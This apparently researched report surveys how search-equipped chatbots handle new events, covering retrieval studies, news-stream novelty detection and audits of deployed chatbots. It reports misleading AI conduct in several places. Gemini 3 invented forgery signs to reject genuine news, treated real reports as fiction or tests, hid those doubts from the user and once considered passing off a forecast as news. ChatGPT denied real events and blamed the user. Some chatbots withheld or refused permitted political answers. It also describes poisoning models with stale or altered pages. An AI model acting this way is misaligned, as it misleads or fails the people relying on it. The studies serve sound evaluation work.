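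Ranking newer pages higher can push the right page down the results when a question concerns the past. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that web search tended to return current statutes for questions about earlier law, although the paper's overall evidence for a bias towards recent material was mixed.

A page's date may also be wrong. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that a page can keep its original publication date after someone updates the text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows an article dated January 2024 that mentions the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

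The way a search is run can greatly affect accuracy. Kale ran a Google search for each question about a recent change and had the same models summarise the top two results. Accuracy was between 85% and 91%, compared with 61% to 71% when the models used their built-in search. The comparison changed both the search engine and who controlled the search, so it can't show which mattered more.

### Finding the answer and still getting it wrong

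The most detailed study of what happens next is *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its test set, TREK, has 144 English questions about fast-changing facts. Experts rewrote 64 of these until leading models consistently failed them.

Search improved every model's overall accuracy. GPT-5.4 rose from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34.0% to 64.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B only from 11.8% to 16.0%. GPT-5.4 had probably learned many of the answers in training, which would help explain its high score without search. Its training data runs to August 2025, and only 21 of the questions are about 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's larger gain may partly reflect its earlier cutoff of January 2025.

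For each wrong answer, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search results included the pages known to contain the answer, or other pages with the same facts. If they did not, the researchers used a judging model to assess the queries. They attributed the failure to the search engine if the queries were good, and otherwise to the model that wrote them.

In the second test, the researchers reran the model with only the right pages. If it still failed, it had misinterpreted the evidence. If it succeeded, they ran it again with the right pages mixed in with the original search results, and a wrong answer then meant the other pages had distracted it. Since both tests applied to every failure, a single failure could have two causes.

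Problems with using the evidence appeared in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Problems with the queries or the search engine appeared in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini's, so the search results contained the necessary evidence in roughly three-quarters of failures. Distraction was the main problem, though misinterpretation became more common on harder questions. These figures exclude cases where the answer key was wrong, usually because it was out of date.

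Kale reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing only 7% to 16% of failures on questions about recent changes to the model misusing good evidence. The two studies tested different things. Kale's questions needed one simple fact, and the models could search at most twice, so finding the right page was most of the task. Hu and colleagues asked harder questions and let models search repeatedly, so the models found more of the right evidence but then had to reconcile it. Kale also assigned each failure a single cause and counted outdated results as a problem with the sources.

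Retrieval still matters for the strongest models. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's built-in search with two outside services, its accuracy fell to 36.1% with one and 41.0% with the other, both below the 48.6% it achieved with no search. The finding that reasoning is the main bottleneck therefore applies to models that already have a good search engine.

### When the newest page is wrong

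Many tests of conflicting evidence would not reveal this weakness in reasoning. In the two earlier benchmarks closest to TREK, almost all the misleading pages are older than the right one, so a program could score well by always picking the newest page. In real search results, the newest page is not always right. Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks who Velland's prime minister is, and the search returns four pages.

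| Date shown | Content |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | A profile of Prime Minister Tomas Orr |
| May 2025 | Ines Marr succeeds Orr as prime minister |
| October 2026 | Paul Dent, acting prime minister while Marr is on a trade mission, opens a bridge |
| November 2026 | The 2023 profile of Orr, copied to another site with a new date |

A system that picks the newest page will answer Orr, or Dent if it discards the copied profile and picks the next newest. The right answer is Marr, which the October page supports because a prime minister on a trade mission is still prime minister. To find this, a system has to work out which office and period each page describes. It should also doubt that Orr could have returned to power without any report of it.

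Hu and colleagues built a controlled benchmark that included distractor pages. Some were outdated, and some were true and often newer but answered a slightly different question. Others came from invented sites with names like totally-real-news.info, and were either old pages republished with new dates or copies of the right page altered to support a false answer. The table shows accuracy when models received the right pages and answered directly.

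| Distractors added to the right pages | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| A mix that also includes republished and altered pages | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same mix with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

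Each condition had a similar number of distractors, so the differences come mainly from their type. Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while the hardest mix lowered it by about 37. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of correct and invented pages. Relying on the source is often sensible, especially for news that a model can't check. But these models had several pages to compare and still missed many contradictions that should have exposed the false pages.

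Asking the model to discard unsuitable pages before answering helped against deliberate falsehoods, raising GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the mix with visible addresses from 43.1% to 57.6%. With only genuine distractors, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports that filtering search results raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are hard to locate online. This task differs from resolving conflicts, but the result also suggests that models do better with fewer irrelevant pages.

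The order in which a model reads pages can also affect its answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), nearly all the models adopted a wrong answer more often when the page supporting it came first. Hu and colleagues found that the position of the correct page had no significant effect, but their models received every page at once. Order seems to matter more when a model opens pages one by one, perhaps because the first page influences what it looks for next.

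### Outdated pages that override correct answers

A model can also know the current answer and lose it because of an old page. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software or the policies of online platforms. In one legal case, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine of judicial deference to federal agencies. The researchers measured how often an outdated document made a model abandon a correct answer:

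poisoning rate = correct answers overturned by the document / answers that were correct without it

When given an old document with a clearly marked date, Llama 3.1 8B changed 30% of its correct answers to medical questions, and Qwen2.5 7B changed 37%. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Even a strong model like GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers in a similar test.

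Across four open models and all four subjects, poisoning rates ranged from 17% to 91%. The prompt in those runs labelled the old document "most current" and included an instruction to follow it. The instruction had a large effect, and with it in place the label made no detectable difference. The lower rates are therefore a better guide to a system that only supplies search results, and the higher rates to one that instructs its model to trust them.

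When the researchers supplied up-to-date documents instead, models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. The models readily accepted both outdated and current documents, which fits their wider tendency to follow the context they are given, but they had no way to tell whether a document still applied.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 old documents, changing only the date on which the model had to answer. They measured the change in its behaviour as

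gap = share of old answers while the document was valid − share of old answers after it had lapsed

A perfect score is 1. When the prompt gave only dates, the four models scored between 0.04 and 0.14. When it also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B scored 1.00 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.94 or 1.00, depending on the format. The two smaller models scored between 0.18 and 0.42.

The low scores are partly due to missing information. A document's age shows only that its advice may no longer apply, so a model needs information about the change from another source. Training cannot supply that information if the change came after the cutoff. Stating an end date is therefore a good remedy for laws and official guidance, which often have one, but a newspaper profile of Tomas Orr does not include the date he will leave office.

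Reordering the results to favour recent documents reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

### Writing the answer

Even after a successful search, a chatbot may still use old knowledge in its reply. Amani and colleagues found that at least 15% to 20% of the claims in chatbots' answers had no support in any of the search results. These claims, which probably came from the model's weights, were also less accurate. On ChatGPT, their average accuracy score was 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A reply might correctly name Marr and link to a news report, then describe her government's policies as though Orr were still in charge.

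Search can make such errors harder to notice because it raises models' confidence. Kale compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. On questions about older facts, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 0.08 without search to 0.21 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy improved, but its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether a particular answer was correct.

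### What search can do for each kind of newness

Search works well when a value has changed, such as who holds an office. The query is easy to write because the country and the office already have names, and a single page can settle the question. Kale achieved up to 91% accuracy with Google, which suggests that many of the remaining errors on such questions are avoidable.

An event that was thought very unlikely is also easy to look up once somebody mentions it, because a query like "Velland monarchy abolished" contains only familiar words. But if a user asks what the king will say at the opening of parliament, the model has little reason to check whether Velland still has a king. It may search for the speech, find last year's and summarise it.

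Web search can find a new movement once it has a distinctive name, just as it helped GPT-5.6 Sol define new Korean words. If the movement reuses an old word, most pages will use the old sense, although a search engine may adapt to the new sense before the language model does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The results favoured military engagements, apparently because the date became associated with the 2023 attack on Israel. A similar search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, did not favour military engagements.

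Before a movement has a settled name, the model has to search by description. For the early Quorates, the query might be "Velland voters lottery vote together", which would also bring up pages about prize draws and jury selection. Local reports might use other words, such as "the Tuesday people" or "the draw". The model also needs some sign that the movement exists, or it would have no reason to combine lotteries with bloc voting in a search.

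Search helps least when a long-standing pattern no longer holds. A query about Velland's mining towns would return fifty years of articles saying that the towns predict the national result, and no article would give the date when this stopped being true. If an analyst has already noticed the change, search may find the analysis. Otherwise the system has to collect recent election results and test the rule itself, which it will do only if something makes it doubt the rule. Detecting such changes before anyone asks about them requires a program that reads the news continuously.

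## Programs built to notice new events in a stream of news

Researchers were building programs to notice events that nobody had asked about long before today's chatbots existed. Such a program reads each article as it arrives and flags the ones that seem to report something new, whereas a chatbot responds when somebody asks it something.

### First story detection

In September 1996 the US defence agency DARPA began a pilot study called Topic Detection and Tracking with two universities and the speech-recognition company Dragon Systems. The pilot ended in October 1997 and grew into yearly evaluations that ran until 2004. *Topic Detection and Tracking Pilot Study* (Allan, Carbonell and colleagues, 1998) describes a test collection of nearly 16,000 stories from 1994 and 1995, about half from Reuters and half from CNN. The study defined an event as a unique thing that happens at some point in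 time, so the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo is an event but volcanic eruptions in general are not. Annotators marked every story that discussed any of 25 chosen events.

The programs received the stories in date order and had to decide whether each was the first report of an event before they received the next story. Fiscus and Doddington's *Topic Detection and Tracking Evaluation Overview* lists this as "first story detection", one of the research programme's five tasks. The pilot study covered 25 events, so it had only 25 first stories. To create more test cases, the researchers deleted the first story about each event and ran the programs again, so that the second story became the first. They repeated this until they had deleted ten stories per event.

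The basic method has four steps:

1. Turn the new story into a vector, a list with one number per word. The number is higher if the word occurs often in the story and lower if it occurs in many other stories.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and that of every earlier story. It is 0 if the two stories share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.
3. Find the most similar earlier story and calculate novelty = 1 − similarity. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, flag the story as new.
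4. Store the story for later comparisons.

The University of Massachusetts system worked this way. Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues report in *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines* that it performed best with a similarity threshold of about 0.2, which means it flagged any story with a novelty above roughly 0.8.

Suppose an early report on the Quorates has four important words, "lottery", "vote", "Quorate" and "town", and the nearest earlier story has "minister", "resign", "budget" and "vote". If every word counts equally, the similarity is 0.25 and the novelty is 0.75, which is too low for the program to flag the story. If the common words "vote", "town" and "minister" have a weight of 0.2, "lottery", "resign" and "budget" 0.4, and the unfamiliar "Quorate" 0.8, the similarity falls to 0.07, the novelty rises to 0.93, and the program flags the story.

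A distinctive new name therefore helps a lot. The end of Velland's monarchy might be harder to detect, even though it is far more surprising. If republicans have demanded abolition for years, newspapers already contain many stories with the same words. Surprisal is another possible measure of novelty. Dragon Systems used an early measure related to it, flagging a possible new event when its language models became worse at predicting the text.

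The opposite problem is that two separate events can look alike. A report of this year's election resembles reports of the last one. Carnegie Mellon University's program therefore compared each story only with those in a recent window, and gave less weight to the older stories in that window.

### The cost of misses and false alarms

A lower novelty threshold catches more new events but also raises more false alarms. Manmatha, Feng and Allan (2002), in *A Critical Examination of TDT's Cost Function*, give the programme's formula for combining the two errors:

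C = C(miss) × P(miss) × P(target) + C(fa) × P(fa) × (1 − P(target))

P(miss) is the share of target stories that the program misses, and P(fa) is the share of other stories that it wrongly flags. In first story detection, the targets are the first reports. The organisers set the cost of a miss at 1 and of a false alarm at 0.1, and assumed that 2% of stories were targets. This gives

C = 0.02 × P(miss) + 0.098 × P(fa)

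A program that misses 30% of first stories and wrongly flags 5% of the others gets a penalty of 0.0109, made up of 0.006 for the misses and 0.0049 for the false alarms. A program that never flags anything gets 0.02, and one that flags everything gets 0.098.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%. Manmatha and colleagues found that, in one of the programme's collections, stories on a given topic made up an average of only 0.2% of the total. If first stories were that rare, the program in the example would score about 0.0056, which is worse than the 0.002 for flagging nothing. Whether a program is worth using therefore depends on how rare first stories are in the news stream.

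These penalties also determine how sure a program must be before it flags a story as new. If it thinks a story is new with probability p, the expected penalty is p for staying silent and 0.1 × (1 − p) for flagging it, so it should flag the story whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Anyone who wants to catch new movements early has to accept that many of the flags will be wrong.

### Why the task proved hard

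The Massachusetts system scored 0.811 in the programme's third evaluation, on a scale where a program that flags nothing scores 1. Allan and colleagues had spent two months one summer working on the problem without much improvement, and they concluded that simple comparisons of stories had reached their limit.

Their argument starts from tracking, the easier task of finding further stories about a known event. A perfect tracker would solve first story detection, because a story that belongs to no known event must be the first about a new one. But small tracking errors add up. If a tracker wrongly matches an unrelated story to a given event only 0.5% of the time, and the program follows 200 events, it has about a 63% chance of wrongly matching the first story about a new event to at least one of them (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, assuming the errors are independent) and so missing the new event.

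Allan and colleagues thought that many uses would require missing fewer than 10% of first stories with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. They calculated that tracking would have to improve twentyfold to achieve this, and saw little reason to expect that it would. Their argument applies only to programs built on tracking. Accuracy had still not improved significantly when the programme's workshops ended in 2004.

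Even a program that performed as well as hoped would leave an editor with plenty to read. If Velland's media publish 10,000 articles a day and 20 are first reports, the program would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 50. Most of the 18 would presumably be about road accidents, football transfers and similar events.

Speed was another obstacle, because comparing each story with every earlier one takes longer as the archive grows. Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2010), in *Streaming First Story Detection with Application to Twitter*, solved this with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors into the same bucket. The program cuts the space of vectors with random planes and records which side of each plane a message falls on. Two vectors at an angle θ fall on the same side of all n planes with probability

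P(same bucket) = (1 − θ/180°)ⁿ

With ten planes, two messages with a similarity of 0.9 share a bucket about 21% of the time, and two with no words in common do so about 0.1% of the time. Using twenty independent sets of planes raises the chance of sharing at least one bucket to about 99% for the similar pair and 2% for the other. The program then compares each message with the few in its buckets, and it limits bucket size so that the time per message stays constant.

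Petrović and colleagues' system was more than ten times as fast as an established one, with similar accuracy. They ran it on 160 million Twitter posts, where news of celebrity deaths spread fastest. *Twitter-scale New Event Detection via K-term Hashing* (Wurzer, Lavrenko and Osborne, 2015) later presented another method that takes constant time and memory. Neither method removes the difficulty that Allan and colleagues identified, because faster comparison does not make similar events easier to tell apart.

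### Language models as news sorters

Newer programs usually replace word counts with embeddings, vectors that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. This could help before a movement has a settled name, because "the draw" and "the voting lottery" can have similar vectors. *Real-time News Story Identification* (Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues, 2025) combined embeddings with the names of people and places to sort a month of Slovene news into stories as the articles appeared.

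A language model can also read the articles and make the decision itself. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, tested this with 15,354 articles about 605 events from six large news stories. One was South Korea's martial law crisis, which began after the training cutoffs of most of the models. The models received a week's articles one at a time and either assigned each to an existing topic or started a new one.

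The researchers scored each article on how many of the articles the model grouped with it covered the same event, and how many of the articles on that event the model had grouped with it. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters averaged 86 out of 100 with one article per event and 68 with ten. Models with at least 70 billion parameters stayed between 82 and 87. But even when given key facts about each event, the large models produced the right number of topics in at most 51% of cases. A typical error was merging the Republican debates with the Iowa caucus.

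This suggests that larger models are fairly good at keeping related articles together but much less reliable at deciding where a new topic starts, which is the decision needed to notice new events. The tested models were already old, with cutoffs in 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better. The test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the researchers had already chosen six important stories and removed the rest of the news.

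### Spotting a topic before it forms

A new movement may first appear in a single article that fits no existing topic. *C-Unseen* (2026) explains that older methods for finding such "weak signals" look for keywords that are still rare but growing quickly. It also warns that forecasting methods based on language models tend to favour frequent patterns, which would make them more likely to miss anything new.

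In *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*, Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia (2026) tried to predict which odd articles would turn out to be the start of a topic. They collected 1,616 French articles about hydrogen energy and 2,445 about climate change from the spring of 2025. Each day, a program grouped all the articles so far, leaving out any that weren't close to a group. An article counted as a success if it was left out on the day it appeared and later joined a topic that had not existed then. They repeated the grouping with 11 embedding models and used only articles on which enough of the models agreed.

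They then trained a classifier on what was known at publication. Its score, F1, combines precision P (the share of flagged articles that were successes) and recall R (the share of successes that the classifier flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When trained only on earlier articles, the classifier scored 0.76 on hydrogen and 0.80 on climate, while flagging every article would have scored 0.29 and 0.14. Nearly all the useful information came from an article's position among the embeddings. Successful articles tended to be far from existing topics, in sparse and uneven surroundings. Tone, length, names mentioned and early sharing on X added little. In one case, the classifier gave a probability above 99% to a 2 April article about archaeological sites threatened by climate change, and a topic on climate and cultural heritage formed 15 days later.

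These scores probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers discarded ambiguous articles by looking at what happened later, which a live system cannot do. Under the most lenient rule for discarding articles, which kept most of them, the classifier scored 0.77 to 0.78 even when it could learn from later articles. Flagging everything would have scored about 0.61 to 0.62 on the same articles, so the real advantage was much smaller.

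A "topic" here is also any group of at least five similar articles, so five articles about a celebrity's diet could form one as easily as five about the Quorates. Zve and colleagues state that a flag is not evidence that an article is important or new, or that it will influence events. The program detects a change in the text, but someone still has to work out what caused it and whether it matters. A language model with web search could investigate each flag, and the flag would prompt a search that the model would otherwise have no reason to run.

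### Change that has no first story

Some of the most important political changes happen too gradually for any of these methods to detect. Suppose Velland's government starts ignoring a few more of the constitutional court's rulings each year. Every report closely resembles last month's, so a program that compares each story with the most similar earlier one never flags any of them. A program that represents a topic by the average of its stories can also miss the change, because the average shifts with it.

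A different approach is to choose something to count and test whether small deviations are accumulating. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control in factories. According to JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a page from the makers of a statistics program, it can detect small shifts and gradual drift without any sudden jump. The test starts from S(0) = 0 and updates a running total with each observation x(t):

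S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds h. x(t) could be the number of ignored rulings in month t, measured in standard deviations above the old average. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the maximum stops a run of good months from hiding a later decline.

If every month is one standard deviation above the old average, with k = 0.5 and h = 2, the total rises by 0.5 a month and triggers the alarm in the fifth month, when it reaches 2.5. A rule that required a single month three standard deviations above average would never trigger. If every month were only 0.6 standard deviations above average, the CUSUM alarm would take 21 months, and at 0.5 or below it would never come.

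Here too, a higher h means fewer false alarms but more missed changes. If nothing had changed and x were normally distributed noise, false alarms would occur about every 39 months with h = 2 and about every 340 months with h = 4, according to a standard approximation. Doubling h would delay the alarm in the example from the fifth month to the ninth, which seems worth accepting when the change takes years.

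CUSUM could also monitor the old rule about Velland's mining towns, but national elections are so infrequent that collecting five observations might take twenty years. Local elections or polls would provide data faster. Somebody must already suspect, though, that the rule or the court is worth monitoring. Newspaper counts also depend on what journalists choose to report. Stories about ignored rulings may increase only because editors have become interested, and if the government intimidates the press, the count could fall while the court gets weaker.

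### Early warning of political violence

Conflict forecasters can use both text and decades of event counts. One of the best-known systems, the Violence and Impact Early Warning System (VIEWS), combines many statistical models. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) calls it the leading benchmark in the field and describes its monthly forecasts for small squares of the map in Africa and the Middle East, up to 36 months ahead.

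Much of the accuracy of such systems comes from data on where fighting has already happened. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports a model that used only past patterns of violence. Only the best version of VIEWS outperformed it over 36 months, and the difference was slight. The simpler model had an AUC of 0.93, meaning it gave a randomly chosen place with conflict a higher risk score than a randomly chosen peaceful one 93% of the time. But its average precision was only 0.27, because conflict is rare and even a good ranking puts many peaceful places near the top.

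In *From newswire to nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) argue that models based on past violence cannot predict when a new conflict will begin or an existing one will end. News may help. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes in news topics helped predict violence even in countries with no previous conflict. Croicu and von der Maase trained language models directly on news agency reports to predict whether fighting between two named groups would escalate, and report better forecasts than those from models based on past violence. But the 25 pairs of groups they tested already featured heavily in the news, so their results don't show that the method would notice a new armed movement.

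*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two language models from 2024 without such training, and they did poorly. The models had to predict whether deaths in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level in the next 30 days. Deaths exceeded that level in 132 of the 660 cases, which came from 22 countries.

| Forecaster | Information supplied | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | None | 0.333 |
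| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | Eleven measures of recent violence, no country name | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Country and dates | 0.374 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | The same, plus three months of event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | The same, plus three months of event counts | 0.168 |

Given only the country and dates, Llama answered yes for all 210 cases in the seven countries with the least news coverage per violent event. GPT-4o answered no for all 120 cases in the four countries with the most, including Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models classify countries as violent or peaceful instead of forecasting. The comparison with logistic regression is somewhat unfair, because the language models first received no recent information and then only event counts, although the question was about deaths. Still, adding the counts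 should not have made their forecasts worse. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) gives a language model much more information, with 60 days of conflict statistics along with news topics and the forecasts of two statistical models.

News coverage varies widely between countries, and better models would not change that. For 2020 to 2026, Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language articles per violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel. A program that monitors the English-language press could therefore flag a minor incident in Israel and miss a new armed group in Myanmar because few articles mentioned it.

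## What deployed chatbots did with real news

Researchers controlled the prompts and documents in most of the experiments described so far. A commercial chatbot adds instructions, search tools and filters that its users can't see, and people ask it about events while the first reports are still coming in. Journalists and users have recorded several failures under these conditions.

### The summer of 2024

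On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) reports that five hours later ChatGPT was still denying that an assassination attempt had happened. Meta AI replied that it had nothing recent or credible on the subject. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered "Was Trump shot?" by saying there were no reports of anyone being shot, although the same answer included accurate details of the incident with links.

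The newspaper kept testing for another week. In the hour after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July, most of the chatbots still listed him as a candidate. Microsoft's Copilot confirmed the withdrawal almost at once but refused to answer the broader question of who was running. Meta AI correctly named J.D. Vance as Trump's running mate, then deleted the answer and replaced it with a link to voting information. A chatbot that gives no answer about politics may therefore have the information but withhold it because its developer is cautious about elections.

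ChatGPT corrected its answer about Biden within an hour, and its answer about the shooting by the next day. Training a new model takes much longer, so the news almost certainly reached ChatGPT through its context. But Perplexity's answers showed that web access was not enough by itself. On the day Biden tested positive for covid, Perplexity also said that he did not have it, adding that the health of public figures can change rapidly.

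OpenAI told the newspaper that ChatGPT was not a real-time product, and Perplexity recommended news outlets for breaking stories. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) also notes that people were using chatbots without understanding that they were not intended as sources of breaking news. This was a reasonable defence of ChatGPT in 2024, but a weaker one for Meta AI, which suggested news updates when people asked what they could use it for.

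### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. The model's training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy gave it news articles and images, it accused him of trickery and pointed out details that supposedly proved they were AI-generated. He then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool, which left the model without an internet connection. After he turned on the tool, the model accepted the date and apologised.

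Some of this doubt was reasonable, because one person supplied all the evidence, whereas users do not control what a web search returns. But the images were genuine, so the model invented signs of forgery to support a conclusion it had already reached. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, in which case a wrong date might explain the whole exchange.

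In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair (2025) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The model's reasoning, which Google shows users in lightly summarised form, treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025 and included doubts that GPT-5 was a real model. The model then returned the edits without mentioning any of this. A wrong date cannot explain the behaviour, because the system prompt gave the correct one, 18 November 2025.

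In February 2026 another user described the same behaviour with search turned on. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had suggested that the search results were satire or came from an alternate reality. When asked about the vice president hosting a talk show, it concluded that the results were simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled information about the future. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered writing a forecast and presenting it as news.

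The user reported that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. Treating news as hypothetical may do little harm when a model only has to repeat or edit it. It could matter much more if the model had to decide whether to warn somebody about a coup, because it might not warn them if it thought the coup was fictional.

### Why real news might look like fiction

One explanation is that if a model's training text ends in 2024, nearly everything in it about November 2025 is a forecast, a plan or a story. A model that learned this pattern would also tend to treat a later news report about that month as a forecast or a story. In the terms of Xie and colleagues' theory, "fiction set in the near future" would be the hidden concept that best fits the prompt.

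This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because every chatbot's training text ends before its public release and so all of them should have this problem. The user who wrote in February also worked with Claude and GPT models but complained about the problem only in Gemini. The difference may come from post-training, which van Adrichem and colleagues found largely determines the year a model states.

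Blair found that Gemini 3 often mistook real situations for tests, and suggests that this happened because Google trained it too heavily on test-like tasks. Tests often contain invented news, which would give such a model a reason to doubt what it reads. Blair also reports that the model could reproduce a code that researchers put in benchmark files so that developers can keep those files out of training data. This is weaker evidence, because the code also appears in ordinary web pages that discuss it, and Google filters out test questions rather than pages containing the code.

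Another user proposed that the doubts are a side effect of security training. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and this training might make models suspicious of strange documents in general. The explanation would fit the doubts about search results, but there is no direct evidence for it.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could give the model the same invented news story dated either 2023 or 2025, once in a casual conversation and once in an exam format. The date should make the larger difference if the training text is the main cause, and the format should matter more if the model has learned to expect tests. The reasoning Google displays can't settle the question, because a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer.

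### The dispute over Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired magazine, asked several chatbots a question that assumed the capture had happened. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had caused the confusion. Perplexity also rejected the premise and stated that Maduro was still president as of late 2025.

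Wired called these answers "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT Wired used. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disputed this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the centre asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argues that if a company advertises web search, its chatbot's failure to search for the answer to a simple question about current events is a "product defect".

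The Tow Center's account of the cause is more convincing. News organisations had already reported the capture when Barrett asked, and two of the chatbots got it right. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to the answer. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT's weights contained no record of the capture, but not why ChatGPT denied it. A model whose information ends in September 2024 has no evidence about whether a raid took place in January 2026.

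A single retest can't show exactly what went wrong, though. By 5 January much more had been written about the raid, and OpenAI might have changed how ChatGPT handled such questions. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that the error disappeared within a couple of hours, which he attributes to a patch by OpenAI's staff. But the error could also have disappeared if ChatGPT searched only some of the time, more or less at random. Asking the identical question twenty times in the first hour would have helped distinguish these explanations.

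Whether this counts as a defect depends partly on what companies owe their users. Searching costs money and slows answers down, and any automatic rule for when to search will sometimes be wrong. But users can't see the rule, and CJR quotes OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question, so someone who gets an answer without a search could reasonably assume none was needed. The denials made this worse by implying that the user had fallen for misinformation. A statement that the model's information ended in September 2024 and that it had not searched would have avoided this, even if not searching was a mistake.

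Marcus argues that language models by themselves correlate words but lack "stable, revisable world models", so companies have to fix one error after another as the world changes. This can't explain why some chatbots were right in January and others were wrong, because Claude and Gemini are also built on language models. Sun and colleagues' experiments also showed that models can revise an answer when the news is in their context. Marcus's argument is stronger about what happens afterwards, because a chatbot that finds the news through search does not store it in its weights. His argument also fits Gemini 3's tendency to treat accurate reports as hypothetical better than it fits the Maduro case.

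### How often chatbots get the news wrong

Case reports like these show that a failure can happen, and retesting the chatbot soon afterwards sometimes helps identify the cause. The reports can't show how often failures happen, because people publish the surprising answers and not the many correct ones. Estimating the failure rate requires an audit, in which researchers ask each chatbot a fixed set of questions and count the errors.

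In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues ran the largest audit of chatbots on same-day news. For two weeks in February 2026, they wrote 150 questions a day from that day's BBC reports in six languages and put them to six chatbots with search turned on. Each question included the date and five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, and Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o-mini scored 69.0%.

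Without search, the chatbots answered only 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions correctly, while guessing would give 20%. More than 70% of all errors happened because a chatbot found no useful page or relied on one that gave different details. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models mostly misused good evidence. The results probably differ because the BBC questions asked for single facts.

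The audit also gives some idea of how much Gemini 3's doubts about real news affected its answers. Suzgun and colleagues labelled an error an "inference override" when a model put its own reasoning or earlier beliefs ahead of the evidence it had found. These overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. Gemini 3 Pro got 6.3% of the questions wrong, so overrides affected about 1.3% of its answers. This fits the users' reports of strange reasoning followed by mostly correct answers.

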